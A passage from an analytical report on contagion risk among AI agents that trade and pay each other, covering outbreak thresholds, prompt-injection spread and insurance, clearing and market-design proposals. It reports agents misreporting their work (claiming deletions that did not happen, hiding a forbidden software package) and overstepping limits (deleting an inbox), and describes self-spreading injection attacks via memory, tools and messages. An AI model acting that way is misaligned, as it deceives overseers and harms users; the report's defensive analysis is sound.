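Nagaraj and Lee also want regulators to limit how far financial firms can rely on one provider, and to impose a charge that rises with concentration. The European Union and the United Kingdom already have rules for supervising technology suppliers that many financial firms depend on. According to the monograph, no regulator has yet applied such rules to a company on the grounds that its AI model serves many financial agents.

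Operators are unlikely to solve the problem voluntarily. As Ross and colleagues point out, each operator gains from choosing the most capable model, even if the whole market would be safer with more variety. A shared fund could counter this by charging members more if they use a model that many other members use. Operators would then have to disclose which model each agent runs on and report any changes.

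Designers can remove dangerous permissions without knowing which model will fail. An agent that buys data from five suppliers doesn't need permission to pay anyone else. Ordinary software can enforce this restriction, so a fault in the language model would not disable it. A second language model that watches for suspicious payments offers weaker protection if it shares the first model's blind spots. Nagaraj and Lee show that adding monitors based on one model cannot reduce the error rate below a certain minimum, just as adding agents cannot reduce risk below a certain minimum.

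Tighter permissions also make agents less useful, and they limit the losses from a shared failure without preventing it. If each of the 100 wallets could lose at most $10 instead of $40, a fault that emptied them all would cost $1,000, and the $160 fund would cover 16% of that.

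## Compromised agents that spread the compromise to others

A compromise that starts in one agent can spread to agents that run on other models, whereas a faulty model harms only the agents that run on it. In the first section's example, the data agent copied hidden instructions from a web page into its dataset, and the orchestrating agent obeyed them. If the orchestrating agent also copies the instructions into its next orders, every supplier that reads those orders is at risk.

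### How a receiver becomes a sender

A compromise spreads only if the receiving agent follows the hidden instructions and repeats them where another agent will read them. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) surveys threats to agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to memory, tools and messaging. The survey covers the main routes of attack, which are poisoned memory, malicious tools, and tampered messages between agents.

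A compromised agent can reach more agents through a shared record or tool than through a message, because the record or tool can affect every agent that uses it later, even after the compromised agent has gone offline. An agent's own memory can also preserve a compromise. OpenClaw loads an agent's instruction files into the model's context at every turn, and the agent can edit those files, so a planted instruction can keep working for weeks.

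*AutoRedClaw* (2026) tested how often automated attacks could plant lasting instructions in an AI agent. Attacks on OpenClaw's long-term memory file succeeded in 53–73% of 30 cases, depending on the language model. The agent program that runs the model mattered at least as much. With GPT-5.4, attacks on the main instruction file succeeded in 0% to 77% of cases, depending on the program. These figures don't measure how often an agent passed the instruction on to other agents.

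Researchers have produced the full cycle in experiments, and *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviews several of them. In one, Morris II, the text of an email made an AI email assistant leak data and forward the same text to other assistants. In another, Agent Smith, a single manipulated image spread through pairwise chats to almost all of a simulated population of up to one million agents.

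A compromised agent can also persuade another agent to do harm without exploiting any technical flaw. Nagaraj and Lee describe an agent that gives a reason for its request that makes it look authorised. The receiving agent then carries out the request with its own legitimate permissions.

Losses from unpaid debts spread differently from a compromise because each firm's equity absorbs part of the loss. Suppose each firm in a chain owes money to the next and has $15 of equity. If the first loses $45, it absorbs $15 and fails to pay $30. The second absorbs $15 and fails to pay $15, and the third absorbs the remaining $15. Default costs can add to the total, but no creditor loses more than it is owed.

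A malicious instruction does not shrink as it spreads, because each sender keeps its copy. If one agent is compromised at the start and each newly compromised agent compromises two others in the next round, the tenth round adds 1,024 agents. An agent can also lose everything in its wallet because of a message from an agent that owes it nothing.

### The outbreak threshold

Whether a compromise dies out depends on how many others each compromised agent compromises on average. If that average is 0.8, the first agent compromises 0.8 others, those compromise 0.64 more, and so on, for an expected total of 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, including the first. If the average is above 1, each round is larger than the last on average. The outbreak may still die out by chance, but it can also grow until it runs short of new agents to compromise.

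Nagaraj and Lee calculate how far it can grow in a large network with random connections. If *R* is the average number of further compromises per agent, a large outbreak reaches a share *S* of all agents, where

*S* = 1 − e^(−*RS*).

*S* is about 31% when *R* = 1.2 and about 80% when *R* = 2. If the compromise starts in one randomly chosen agent, *S* is also the probability of a large outbreak.

They then add a second route:

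*R* = technical contacts × chance of technical transmission + message contacts × chance of persuasion

Suppose each agent shares tools or login credentials with four others, and a technical attack has a 20% chance of spreading to each of them, so a compromised agent spreads the attack to 0.8 others on average. Each agent can also send text to twelve others, each of which has a 10% chance of accepting a harmful request, so 1.2 accept on average.

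| Measure | Technical route | Persuasion | *R* | Agents reached by a large outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 80% |
| Cut the technical route | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 31% |
| Halve message contacts | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 51% |
| Do both | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | No large outbreak |

Isolating every tool and credential would remove the technical route, but nearly a third of the agents could still be compromised, though only if the reproduction number from persuasion alone exceeds 1. In Nagaraj and Lee's illustration, the two routes contribute 0.8 and 0.4, so cutting either one would end the outbreak.

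The formula assumes that an agent compromised by one route can spread the compromise by both. A persuaded agent might instead be able to pass on only the persuasive request. The threshold then depends on the larger of the two numbers, not their sum. In the example, cutting the technical route would still not stop the spread, because persuasion contributes 1.2, but halving message contacts would.

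Connections are also less evenly distributed in real networks than in random ones. If messages follow the same star pattern as the payments that Ling and colleagues traced, most agents have one contact and a few have very many. Wang and Saxena note that when connections are extremely uneven, the threshold can fall towards zero, so a compromise may spread even if the average number of contacts is low.

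### How close agents are to the threshold

Wang and Saxena estimate how many agents would have to read each message for an outbreak to become possible. They use published success rates for attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads. The last column gives the chance that one compromised agent starts a lasting outbreak.

| Model | Attacks that succeed | Readers needed | Outbreak chance with ten readers |
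|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7% | 10 | 14% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.2% | 4 | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 4 | 97% |

The real thresholds are probably higher, because an agent may obey an instruction without repeating it. If only half of the compromised Claude agents passed it on, an outbreak would need 19 readers instead of ten. The rates also come from tests of single agents, and newer models have since replaced all three. But attacks that adapt to the defences succeed much more often. One set succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 63% of cases, and at that rate two readers are enough for an outbreak.

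The number of agents that read a compromised agent's messages depends on how the system is built. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and found that ten pass free text between agents. In one of them, StockAgent, every agent reads every forum post, so each post reaches more agents as the market grows. Four of the seven designs with released code saved memory without checking what went into it. The review covers research prototypes, and commercial systems may have better controls.

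In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied six OpenClaw agents in a more realistic setting. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, and each had email, chat, file storage and unrestricted access to its own virtual machine. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to mislead or break them. The team found at least ten significant security breaches and saw unsafe practices spread from one agent to another.

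In one case, persuasion alone led an agent to cut off its own access to email, though the persuader was a person and not another agent. A researcher who did not own the agent, Ash, asked it to keep a secret and later to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its email setup instead, with the researcher's approval.

The study establishes that such failures happen, but it was not designed to measure how often, so it cannot show whether *R* was above 1. Shapira and colleagues also gave untrusted people access to the agents' chat channels, against OpenClaw's security advice. Their agents rarely acted without a person's prompting, which would slow an outbreak. An outbreak among agents that trade without approval for each purchase would not be slowed in this way.

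### False information that spreads through healthy agents

Harm can also spread through agents that aren't compromised. If a hijacked agent sells an asset and the price falls, other agents may sell in response. They have received no hidden instructions, so a search for compromised agents would not find them.

False information can also spread within a single trading system. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) fed consistently negative social media posts to systems in which analyst agents report to a coordinating agent. The posts greatly shifted the agents' beliefs and materially reduced returns. Some ways of connecting the agents weakened the effect, but the experiments covered only a few assets and time periods.

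Wang and Saxena measured how language models respond to false news and put the responses into a simulated market. They gave three models 108 descriptions of market conditions, three times each. Half included an unsourced report that the company was under investigation. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of those cases, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in all of them. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of their 300 shares.

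In the simulation, each agent made a decision every four minutes, at staggered times. Without agents, the headline lowered the price by 0.1%. With 400 agents, it lowered the price by about 9.6% on average and by at least 5% in every run. The agents held 120,000 shares in total and sold within about four minutes. Selling that many shares in the same market over ten minutes would lower the price by only 2.6%.

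Timing matters a great deal. When each agent made decisions at its own interval of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, though 600 still caused one in 97%. The simulated market was also thinly traded, so it would take many more agents to crash a heavily traded stock.

A rule that froze orders after a sharp price fall, without input from the language model, reduced the average fall to 1.1%. Requiring agents to confirm the headline with a second source before acting on it reduced the average fall to 0.1%. The setup guaranteed that this second control would work, because no other source ever confirmed the false report. In a real market, another news site might copy the report and appear to confirm it.

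### Buffers and netting during an outbreak

Theft by compromised agents can leave victims unable to pay their debts, so an outbreak can also start a cascade of defaults. Officials have begun to consider how compromises and defaults could combine. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a workshop on how automation and shared technology could alter financial contagion. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026) models how the compromise of an AI vendor could spread through the banking system.

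The three-agent network from the clearing example shows how the two processes interact. Its wallets hold $55, $25 and $5, and C owes an outside supplier $60. Suppose that before any payments fall due, all three agents receive a copied instruction to send their money to an attacker. The table compares four arrangements, again assuming that each operator is liable only for what its agent's wallet holds or receives.

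| Arrangement | Stolen | Supplier's loss | Operators' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wallets | $85 | $60 | $25 |
| Extra buffers of $19 at B and $1 at C | $105 | $60 | $45 |
| Loop of $50 cancelled by netting | $85 | $60 | $25 |
| Each agent can send new payees at most $10 | $25 | $0 | $25 |

The extra $20 confined the damage to A when A made a $45 mistake, but here it only gives the attacker more to steal. Operators could avoid this by keeping reserves in accounts the agents cannot use. These reserves can compensate victims and prevent further defaults, but they don't stop the instruction from reaching the next agent.

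Netting reduces the debts but leaves the connections through which the instruction travels. B still has to read A's orders and deliver the work, even if most of the money they owe each other cancels out. A central counterparty could even add a route if it used a language model to read members' messages about disputed work, because one compromised agent could pass the instruction to the counterparty, which could then pass it to every member. Software that handles only amounts and due dates would give the instruction little opportunity to spread.

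The $10 limit is the only measure in the table that protects the supplier. All three agents are still compromised, and A still fails to pay $5 of its debts and B $8, but the theft is no larger than the operators' original equity.

### Why a shared fund may run out

Suppose 1,000 operators each pay $1.60 into a shared fund. The total of $1,600 covers 40 losses of $40 each. If each agent has a 1% chance of being compromised from outside, ten losses are expected, so the fund can cover four times the expected number.

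Now suppose each compromised agent, starting with the first ten, compromises 0.8 others on average. A version of the formula above that allows for several starting points gives a total of about 45 compromised agents. Together they lose $1,800, which is more than the fund holds, even though the outbreak is below the threshold. If *R* is 2, about 800 agents lose $32,000 in total, and the fund covers only 5% of it.

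The fund would also need time to check each claim, because an operator could stage a compromise to collect money, much as a trader tried to profit at the expense of Hyperliquid's vault. But a long investigation may leave honest operators unable to pay their own debts.

### Measures that limit the spread

Separating agents into isolated groups limits how many of them one compromise can reach. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, dividing a market into ten isolated groups of equal size would reduce the reach of an outbreak with *R* = 2 from 80% of all agents to 8%. This holds only if the compromise starts in one group, since an attacker who starts in all ten can still reach 80%. The separation has to cover messages as well as tools, because otherwise compromised agents can spread the compromise by persuading agents in other groups.

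Halving the number of agents that read each message reduces *R* as much as halving the chance that each reader is fooled, since *R* is the product of the two. A model that is ten times more resistant gives no net protection if each message also reaches ten times as many agents. Using different models may help less against persuasion than against technical attacks. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a technical attack targets a particular implementation, whereas a persuasive request is written for a task that many models perform.

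To make agents less likely to be persuaded, they suggest labelling the source of each text, so that an agent can tell its operator's instructions from another agent's request. Software should also ensure that another agent's request never carries the operator's authority. The data agent could then ask the orchestrating agent for more money, but only the consultancy could approve the request.

Filters can help, but operators should not rely on them alone. Wang and Saxena report that one filter caught every self-copying message in its own test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. They also cite research in which adaptive attacks bypassed 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

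Revoking a compromised agent's permissions can stop it from doing more harm if it happens quickly. If one agent is compromised and each newly compromised agent compromises two others in the next round, there are 15 compromised agents after three rounds and 127 after six. The operator also has to remove the instruction that compromised the agent from memory files and shared records, or the agent may read it again after a restart. The agent's own report that it has deleted the instruction is not enough, because Shapira and colleagues found agents that reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible.

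A spending cap slows the spread only where reaching another agent costs money. If the cheapest job costs $5, a compromised agent that can spend $10 on new suppliers can hire at most two. It can still send free messages to thousands of agents, so a marketplace would need a separate limit on messages.

The action an agent takes on reaching its limit also matters. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, a rule that made agents stop trading after a 3% loss kept them from deepening falls that had begun elsewhere. When the rule instead made them sell at that point, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each sale pushed other agents past their limits. Agents that buy services would make a similar mistake if they automatically cancelled every open order on reaching a cap, which could leave healthy suppliers unable to pay their own bills.

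Operators have too little reason to pay for these measures. With *R* = 0.8, one compromise in a large market leads to five losses on average. If each loss is $40, the total is $200, but the first agent's operator bears only $40. Nagaraj and Lee show that operators who decide separately will therefore spend too little on prevention, and that the shortfall grows with the number of others each agent can affect.

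## Three proposals for covering agents' failures: underwriting, a clearinghouse and insurance

If operators had to buy cover against their agents' failures, and paid more to cover riskier agents, they would have a stronger reason to prevent those failures. Victims of those failures would also be more likely to get their money back. Three proposals from 2026 set out ways to do this. The Agentic Risk Standard attaches a guarantee to each job. RAILS is a design for a clearinghouse that decides whether an agent has done what it promised. A report led by an insurance start-up considers how insurers, model developers and governments could share larger losses.

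### A guarantee for a single job

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, April 2026) proposed the Agentic Risk Standard (ARS), a set of rules for holding and releasing money while an agent works. The rules depend on what a user has to hand over before anyone can check the result.

If the job is to write a report, the user risks only the fee. Under ARS, a third party or a program holds the fee in escrow. The provider receives it once an evaluator accepts the work, and the user gets it back if the evaluator rejects the work.

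Escrow cannot protect money that the agent needs for the job. An agent that exchanges currency, for example, must have the user's dollars before it can exchange them. For such jobs, ARS adds an underwriter, a firm that charges a premium and promises to reimburse the user. The underwriter can also require collateral from the provider.

Hua and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a user called Andy, who asks his assistant agent to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars:

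1. The assistant offers a fee of $0.50, and the provider's agent asks for $2. They agree on $2 and sign the same record of the terms.
2. The assistant locks the $2 fee in escrow.
3. The provider's agent asks an underwriter to cover the $10. The underwriter agrees, for a premium of $0.20 and on condition that the provider posts $1 in collateral.
4. Andy pays the premium, and the provider locks up the $1. If the provider refused, the job could go ahead only if Andy formally accepted the whole risk.
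5. The $10 goes to the provider once the assistant and either Andy or the underwriter have approved its release.
6. The provider's agent exchanges the money and submits the bank's receipt, which an evaluator checks against the signed terms.
7. If the job has succeeded, the provider receives its fee and gets its collateral back. If it has failed in a way the policy covers, Andy gets the fee back and claims his loss from the underwriter, up to the policy's limit. The provider can lose its collateral.

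If the whole $10 is lost and the policy covers it in full, Andy loses only his $0.20 premium. The underwriter collects $1.20 in premium and collateral and pays out $10, so it loses $8.80. At these prices, it breaks even when one job in 45 fails.

### Testing the guarantee in a simulation

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs in which users had to pay in advance. The median amount was about $55, and the average chance of failure was 15%. The underwriter asked for more collateral on riskier jobs, and the more it asked for, the more often providers refused. Users estimated the risk from an imperfect memory of 100 earlier jobs and bought cover if their expected loss exceeded the premium.

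The basic premium equalled the loss the underwriter expected after taking the collateral. Underwriters normally add a percentage, called the loading, for costs, profit and the capital they must hold. With no loading, users chose cover for 44.6% of jobs and their average loss fell by 61%, but the underwriter ended with a balance of −1,412. A 10% loading raised that balance to 3,419. When the underwriter charged double the basic premium, users chose cover for 12.6% of jobs and their average loss fell by 24%.

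The 61% figure overstates the benefit to users because it leaves out the premiums they paid. With no loading, premiums on average equal what the underwriter pays out beyond the collateral. As a group, users therefore gain only from the providers' collateral and from risky jobs that don't go ahead. Individual users also benefit by swapping a possible large loss for a small, certain premium.

The insolvency result is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from a single run. Hua and colleagues conclude from it that a premium without loading cannot cover unusually large losses. But the underwriter in this test knew each provider's true chance of failure, so by their own formulas it should break even on average, and another run could have ended in profit. Loading is still necessary in practice, because an underwriter that only breaks even has no income to rebuild its capital after a bad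 year.

Misjudging risk did far more damage. When the underwriter overlooked every bad risk, the formula set the premium at zero, users chose cover for 82% of jobs, and the underwriter's balance fell to −67,483. Users' losses fell by as much as 91% in tests of this kind, but only because the simulation counts every claim as paid, even after the underwriter runs out of money.

### Why a failed job is harder to detect than a missed payment

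ARS moves money according to the evaluator's verdict, but each agreement must define how the evaluator reaches that verdict. This is easy for a debt. If the consultancy owes the data firm $60 by Friday, both can see on Friday whether the money has arrived.

A failed job can look like a success to everyone involved. In an example from *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026), a user needs a 100-watt laptop charger and lets an agent spend up to $60 at approved shops. The agent buys a 65-watt charger for $45 and reports that it matches the request. The payment is valid, the price is within the limit, and the shop has delivered what the agent ordered. Someone has to compare the charger with the original request to discover the failure.

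Much of the evidence also comes from the agent whose work is in question. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) notes that a faulty agent often keeps running and produces plausible but wrong results. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes an agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta, where it was difficult to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. Agents leave sparse records, and running the same agent again may not reproduce the error.

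Even with good records, it may not be clear whether an agent has defaulted. An agent can complete a task but break a rule along the way, or fail because its instructions were unclear. A clearinghouse for agents would have to judge such cases before declaring a default, whereas Nasdaq Clearing only had to see that Einar Aas had not met his margin call.

### How RAILS decides

RAILS, which the Toronto company Evolutionairy AI published in June, is a procedure for answering these questions. Before work starts, the parties sign a record of the obligation. It describes the task, the forbidden actions, the tests the result must pass, the deadlines and the evidence the agent must supply. It also sets the minimum grade of evidence required before money may move.

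| Grade of evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent's own statement | A message that the problem is fixed |
| A statement the agent has signed | A code change signed with the agent's key |
| A witness's signature | A reviewer's signed approval |
| A receipt from an outside system with no stake in the result | A testing service's signed record |
| An attestation from secure hardware | A test log signed inside a protected computer |
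| A cryptographic proof | A proof that a test gave the stated result |

The grades run from weakest to strongest, except that witnesses' signatures and outside receipts are not ranked against each other. A signature only proves who made a statement, so a signed report can still be false.

Several verifiers then examine the evidence. They can be simple programs, language models or people, and each must list the evidence behind its verdict. If any item on the list is below the agreed grade, that verdict doesn't count. By default, RAILS follows the majority of the remaining verdicts, giving more weight to verifiers with better track records.

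De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan apply this to an agent that repairs payment software for $1,500, with $500 of collateral. The agent fixes the fault but adds an outside software package without permission and leaves it out of its report. A language model passes the work, but its verdict doesn't count because it relied on the agent's own report. A simple program finds the forbidden package. RAILS releases $1,300 of the fee, withholds $200 for removing the package, and holds the collateral for a 24-hour appeal period.

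The example reaches the correct result only if one proven breach can outweigh the majority, which the default voting rule does not allow. The other four valid verdicts were passes, including one from a human reviewer who did not object to the package.

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan also tested nine language models as judges on 180 invented cases. When an agent's own statement was the only support for defective work, the models approved between 0% and 96.7% of it. The four models that approved no defective work also rejected at least half of the legitimate work. Some cases came in pairs with identical wording, in which one report was true and the other false. No model approved the true reports more often than the false ones, and a better judge would not have solved the problem because nothing in the text distinguished them.

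RAILS approved none of this defective work because its rules don't allow settlement on evidence that weak. In a further simulation, with jobs worth from $1 to $100,000, a fixed requirement for attestations from secure hardware blocked every job. When small jobs could settle on weaker evidence, 40.7% went through, while jobs representing 99.9% of the money still needed an attestation or stronger evidence. These figures fit a cut-off of about $100. This guards most of the money well, but an attacker can look for many jobs just below the cut-off.

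RAILS guarantees the grade of the evidence behind a verdict, but not that the verdict is true. It assumes that verifiers honestly report what they relied on. In simulations where verifiers colluded with agents, random audits always exposed the cheating eventually, but at a 2% audit rate this took a median of about 547 rounds.

### Margin without a loss pool

RAILS also sets the margin a provider must post. It bases this on a score calculated from the agent's authority, the money at stake, the clarity of the task, whether anyone can undo the agent's actions, the agent's history and the sensitivity of the field. Jobs with the lowest scores settle instantly with one automatic check and no margin, while those with the highest need full collateral and a human arbiter.

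The agent's history is useful only if a bad record follows the operator, but Hu and Chen (2025) point out in *Insured Agents* that many agent protocols make new identities easy to create.

When an agent fails, RAILS can order penalties such as the loss of the agent's collateral, but a separate payment system holds the money and carries out the order. RAILS also leaves the design of any loss pool to such systems, including the pool's size, who pays into it and the order in which its layers absorb losses. Choices of this kind determined who paid for Aas's default after his own collateral ran out. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan acknowledge that they have not proved that the margin is adequate for the losses it is meant to cover.

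RAILS therefore does much less than a central counterparty, because it does not become the buyer to every seller. If the consultancy's wallet is empty, a verdict that the dataset was satisfactory strengthens the data firm's claim but does not get the firm paid.

The procedure helps trace blame through a chain of subcontractors because each subcontract becomes a separate obligation with its own evidence and verdict. If the data firm delivers a bad dataset because the cloud company supplied faulty computing, the records can show both failures. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan leave open how to divide the blame when the final product is unsound.

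Appeals create a problem for such chains because payments can be reversed until the appeal period ends. The data firm might receive its $60 and use $40 of it to pay the cloud company. If the consultancy wins an appeal the next day, the data firm must return $60 but has only $35, made up of the remaining $20 and its original $15. The data firm can avoid this risk by waiting until the payment is final, but then it needs other cash to pay the cloud company.

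### Who would insure which losses

Trout and colleagues' insurance report, published in July, has 37 authors from insurers, AI companies, universities and research groups. One is from GovAI, which studies AI governance. Four, including the lead author, work at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures agents and that Goldman (2025) profiled in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* Some people in the industry think its warnings may be overstated and point to AIUC's commercial interest, as Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

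The report covers all kinds of harm from agents, such as deleted databases and bad advice, so its sums are far larger than today's trade between agents. It divides losses roughly as follows:

| Loss | Who would pay |
|---|---|
| Failures at individual firms | Private insurers, now usually up to tens of millions of dollars per policy |
| Catastrophes of up to about $50 billion | Private insurers, with limited cover |
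| Larger catastrophes | Mostly governments, with private insurers covering a first layer |

Trout and colleagues believe that private cover for a single company could reach billions of dollars by 2030. They suggest exploring several other sources of money for catastrophes, including a mutual (an insurer that its members own) for the companies that develop the most advanced models, and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. But they are firm that governments would have to provide most of the cover above $50 billion.

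If each developer has its own model, the members of a developers' mutual could still pay when one member's model is faulty, whereas operators that share a model may all need money from their fund at once. But three companies supply more than 80% of the market, according to Trout and colleagues, so each member would have to cover a large share of any loss. Weaknesses common to several developers' models could also cause them losses at the same time.

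*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls on Congress to prepare a layered federal backstop for correlated AI losses, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear accidents. After an accident, private insurance pays first, and then all reactor operators contribute to a shared layer. These contributions resemble a clearinghouse's cash call and have the same weakness, which is that the accident may also have damaged the members who must pay.

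### Correlated claims and exclusions

Insurance works best when most customers have no claim in a given year. Trout and colleagues list several things that could lead many customers to claim at once: a fault in a model, a cloud provider or a widely used tool; a weakness common to all language models; a court ruling that expands liability; and an unexpected interaction between agents.

They see some protection in developers running several families of models and in many applications keeping a backup model from another company. A backup helps if a model goes offline, but much less if the model stays online and sends money to the wrong account, because the operator may not know to switch.

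Insurers now control correlated claims mainly by setting low limits and excluding some causes of loss. Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, policies exclude losses that start with a failure at the model's supplier. An operator could therefore insure against its own agent's errors but not against the shared fault that would empty a thousand wallets at once.

To apply such an exclusion, an insurer must prove where the error began. Suppose an agent pays the wrong supplier after a model update. The update may have caused the mistake, or the operator may have given the agent poor instructions and too much authority. Without detailed logs, the insurer and the operator could argue about this for months.

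Many older policies neither include nor exclude AI. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in such policies, and insurers had not priced that risk. Rosanes reports that some insurers now cover AI explicitly, while a standard form introduced in January 2026 lets others exclude injury and property damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies.

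Better pricing will be difficult because agents change quickly. The report estimates that the length of the tasks they can complete alone doubles about every four months, so last year's claims do little to predict next year's. Trout and colleagues want insurers to test agents directly and share data on incidents. ARS depends on the same testing and data. In simulation, its underwriter went deep into debt when it misjudged the risk.

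### A thousand failures in one hour

Suppose 1,000 users each ask an agent to exchange $10 on the same terms as Andy. If each job has an independent 2% chance of failure, about 20 fail. The underwriter collects $200 in premiums, pays $200 in claims and recovers $20 from collateral, so it makes $20.

Now suppose all the providers' agents run on one model, and a faulty update makes them send every user's money to the wrong account within an hour. The users lose $10,000. The table compares what each proposal would do.

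| Proposal | Immediate result | Who bears the remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| ARS | Users get back $2,000 in fees; collateral and premiums provide $1,200 | The underwriter owes $8,800, and users lose whatever it cannot pay |
| RAILS | Verifiers establish which jobs failed, and providers forfeit any margin | The design leaves this to others |
| Insurance | Insurers check the cause and the policy limits | Users or operators, if the policy excludes failures of the model |

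Under ARS, the fees are safe because each user's $2 is still in escrow, but the guarantee on the $10 depends on whether the underwriter can pay. To pay everyone, the underwriter would need capital equal to 44 times its premium income from these jobs. ARS lets underwriters lock reserves in a payout vault but does not require them to. Hua and colleagues' simulation cannot show how large those reserves would need to be because every job in it fails independently.

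RAILS would help establish the facts. The agents might all report success, and a language-model judge built on the same faulty model might accept their reports, but bank receipts would show that the money had gone to the wrong account. However, jobs worth $10 could fall into the band that requires no margin, so there would be nothing to forfeit. RAILS also scores each job separately, and none of its six factors measures how many other agents depend on the same model. It can therefore rate each of a thousand jobs as low-risk even when their combined risk is large.

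Disputes could also overwhelm the people who decide them. If the same failure hit 1,000 jobs large enough to need a human arbiter, and each dispute took ten minutes to decide, the arbiters would need about 167 hours.

An insurer that also covers houses, ships and cars has income that does not depend on any AI model, so it could still pay if every agent in a market failed. Neither underwriting nor a clearinghouse provides this advantage by itself. The advantage disappears if the policy excludes the shared failure. Even if the policy covers it, the insurer may be entitled to treat all the claims as one event with a single limit. An operator with $1 million of cover per event and 1,000 failed jobs costing $10,000 each would then recover only a tenth of its $10 million loss.

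### Protecting one user and protecting the market

ARS gives a single user the clearest protection. Before he releases his money, Andy knows what he will pay, what the guarantee covers and who must reimburse him. Collateral also helps the wider market by discouraging risky providers. In the simulation, it prevented roughly 15–20% of failures because those jobs did not go ahead. But if the data firm had to post $10 of its $15 as collateral, it could pay the cloud company only $5 when the consultancy failed to pay.

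An underwriter that covers many users also creates a new connection between them. If it fails after one model's fault, it can no longer reimburse a user whose provider relied on a different model. The underwriter concentrates risk as a central counterparty does, but isn't backed by a default fund.

RAILS helps users mainly because the fee for bad work may never leave escrow. A trusted verdict on disputed work would also help the market by establishing what is owed, which the clearing calculation needs, but it would not provide the money to pay that debt.

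Insurers can protect the market best by preventing failures. An insurer that covers many of a market's operators bears much of the loss when a compromise spreads between them, so it has a reason to insist on precautions that each operator would neglect alone. Trout and colleagues cite anaesthesia, where doctors and insurers pooled claims data and developed safer practices. Insurers cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who adopted these practices, and deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Insurance was only one cause of that decline, and it has achieved less in computer security, where insured businesses' policies cover only 28% of the losses from an average breach.

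Insurers can also spread a shock by withdrawing cover. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, they stopped offering much of their terrorism cover, which held up construction projects and grounded aircraft until governments intervened. Trout and colleagues describe a scenario in which an AI disaster causes about $100 billion in direct damage but costs the US economy several trillion, partly because insurers cancel cover and businesses stop using AI. Firms that suffered no loss might then have to shut down their agents and leave orders unfinished. A government backstop agreed in advance could give insurers a reason to keep offering cover.

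Even generous cover might not stop a cascade of defaults if the money arrives after the next bill is due. ARS can pay an approved claim automatically if the underwriter has put enough money in the payout vault, but liability claims that go to court can take months or years.

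## Google DeepMind's proposal: separated markets and automatic halts

A market's own rules can slow a failure while it is still spreading, whereas insurers pay afterward. Two 2025 papers from Google DeepMind, both by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, propose such rules for markets in which AI agents trade. *Virtual Agent Economies* examines how separate these markets should be from the rest of the economy. *Distributional AGI Safety* adds automatic halts, small charges on transactions, and bonds that agents forfeit if they cause harm.

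*Distributional AGI Safety* also considers the possibility that many agents with limited abilities could together match general human intelligence, perhaps without anyone noticing, and it designs its rules for a large future network. Neither paper tests its proposals. *Distributional AGI Safety* describes many of its rules as not yet fully developed, and *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends starting with small pilots, such as a market that manages a university campus's electricity.

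### How far to separate the markets

*Virtual Agent Economies* uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets where agents trade. Its permeability is how much events inside and outside it can affect each other. If agents join the existing economy, nothing separates their markets from it, and the paper predicts that this will happen by default. No company or government can change that alone, because permeability depends on what everyone's agents connect to.

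Separation limits a cascade by removing debts that cross the boundary. In the three-agent network, the outside supplier loses money only because C owes it $60. If agents could owe money only to one another, A's mistake could not hurt the supplier, but the supplier could not sell them anything on credit either. *Distributional AGI Safety* accepts that a completely sealed market would be useless, because agents are valuable for their effects on the outside world. Every channel for those effects can also carry harm, a conflict the paper calls the "leakage problem."

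Both papers therefore propose only partial separation. In the second, agents would get outside data through approved interfaces instead of the open web, and people would check outputs such as payments before they took effect. Tomašev and colleagues concede that people may be unable to keep up. The x402 payments that Ling and colleagues traced came to about 450,000 a day and averaged 32 cents each. At ten seconds per payment, checking them all would take about 157 people working eight hours a day.

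A special currency for agents is another way to separate the markets. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests that operators could exchange it for ordinary money under rules that keep the two partly separate, perhaps with people overseeing the exchange. If each operator could convert at most $50 a day into ordinary money, a thief with one account who stole all $85 from the three agents' wallets could remove only $50 on the first day, which leaves time to recover the other $35. But the same limit would stop C from withdrawing the full $60 it owes the supplier, so it would default on $10 even if its wallet were full.

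### Charges and bonds

Tomašev and colleagues suggest a tiny charge on each interaction to stop agents from flooding others with messages. The idea is modelled on proposals to discourage rapid trading by taxing financial transactions. At a hundredth of a cent per message, a data agent that sends 50 messages to win a job would pay half a cent, while an agent that sends a million would pay $100.

The right charge per message is hard to set. Many x402 payments are for ten cents or less, so a charge of one cent per message would make many purchases pointless. A lower charge may not stop a compromised agent, because it spends its operator's money, not the attacker's. At a hundredth of a cent, A's $55 would pay for 550,000 messages, probably more than enough to keep an outbreak above its threshold. The paper acknowledges that such charges have downsides.

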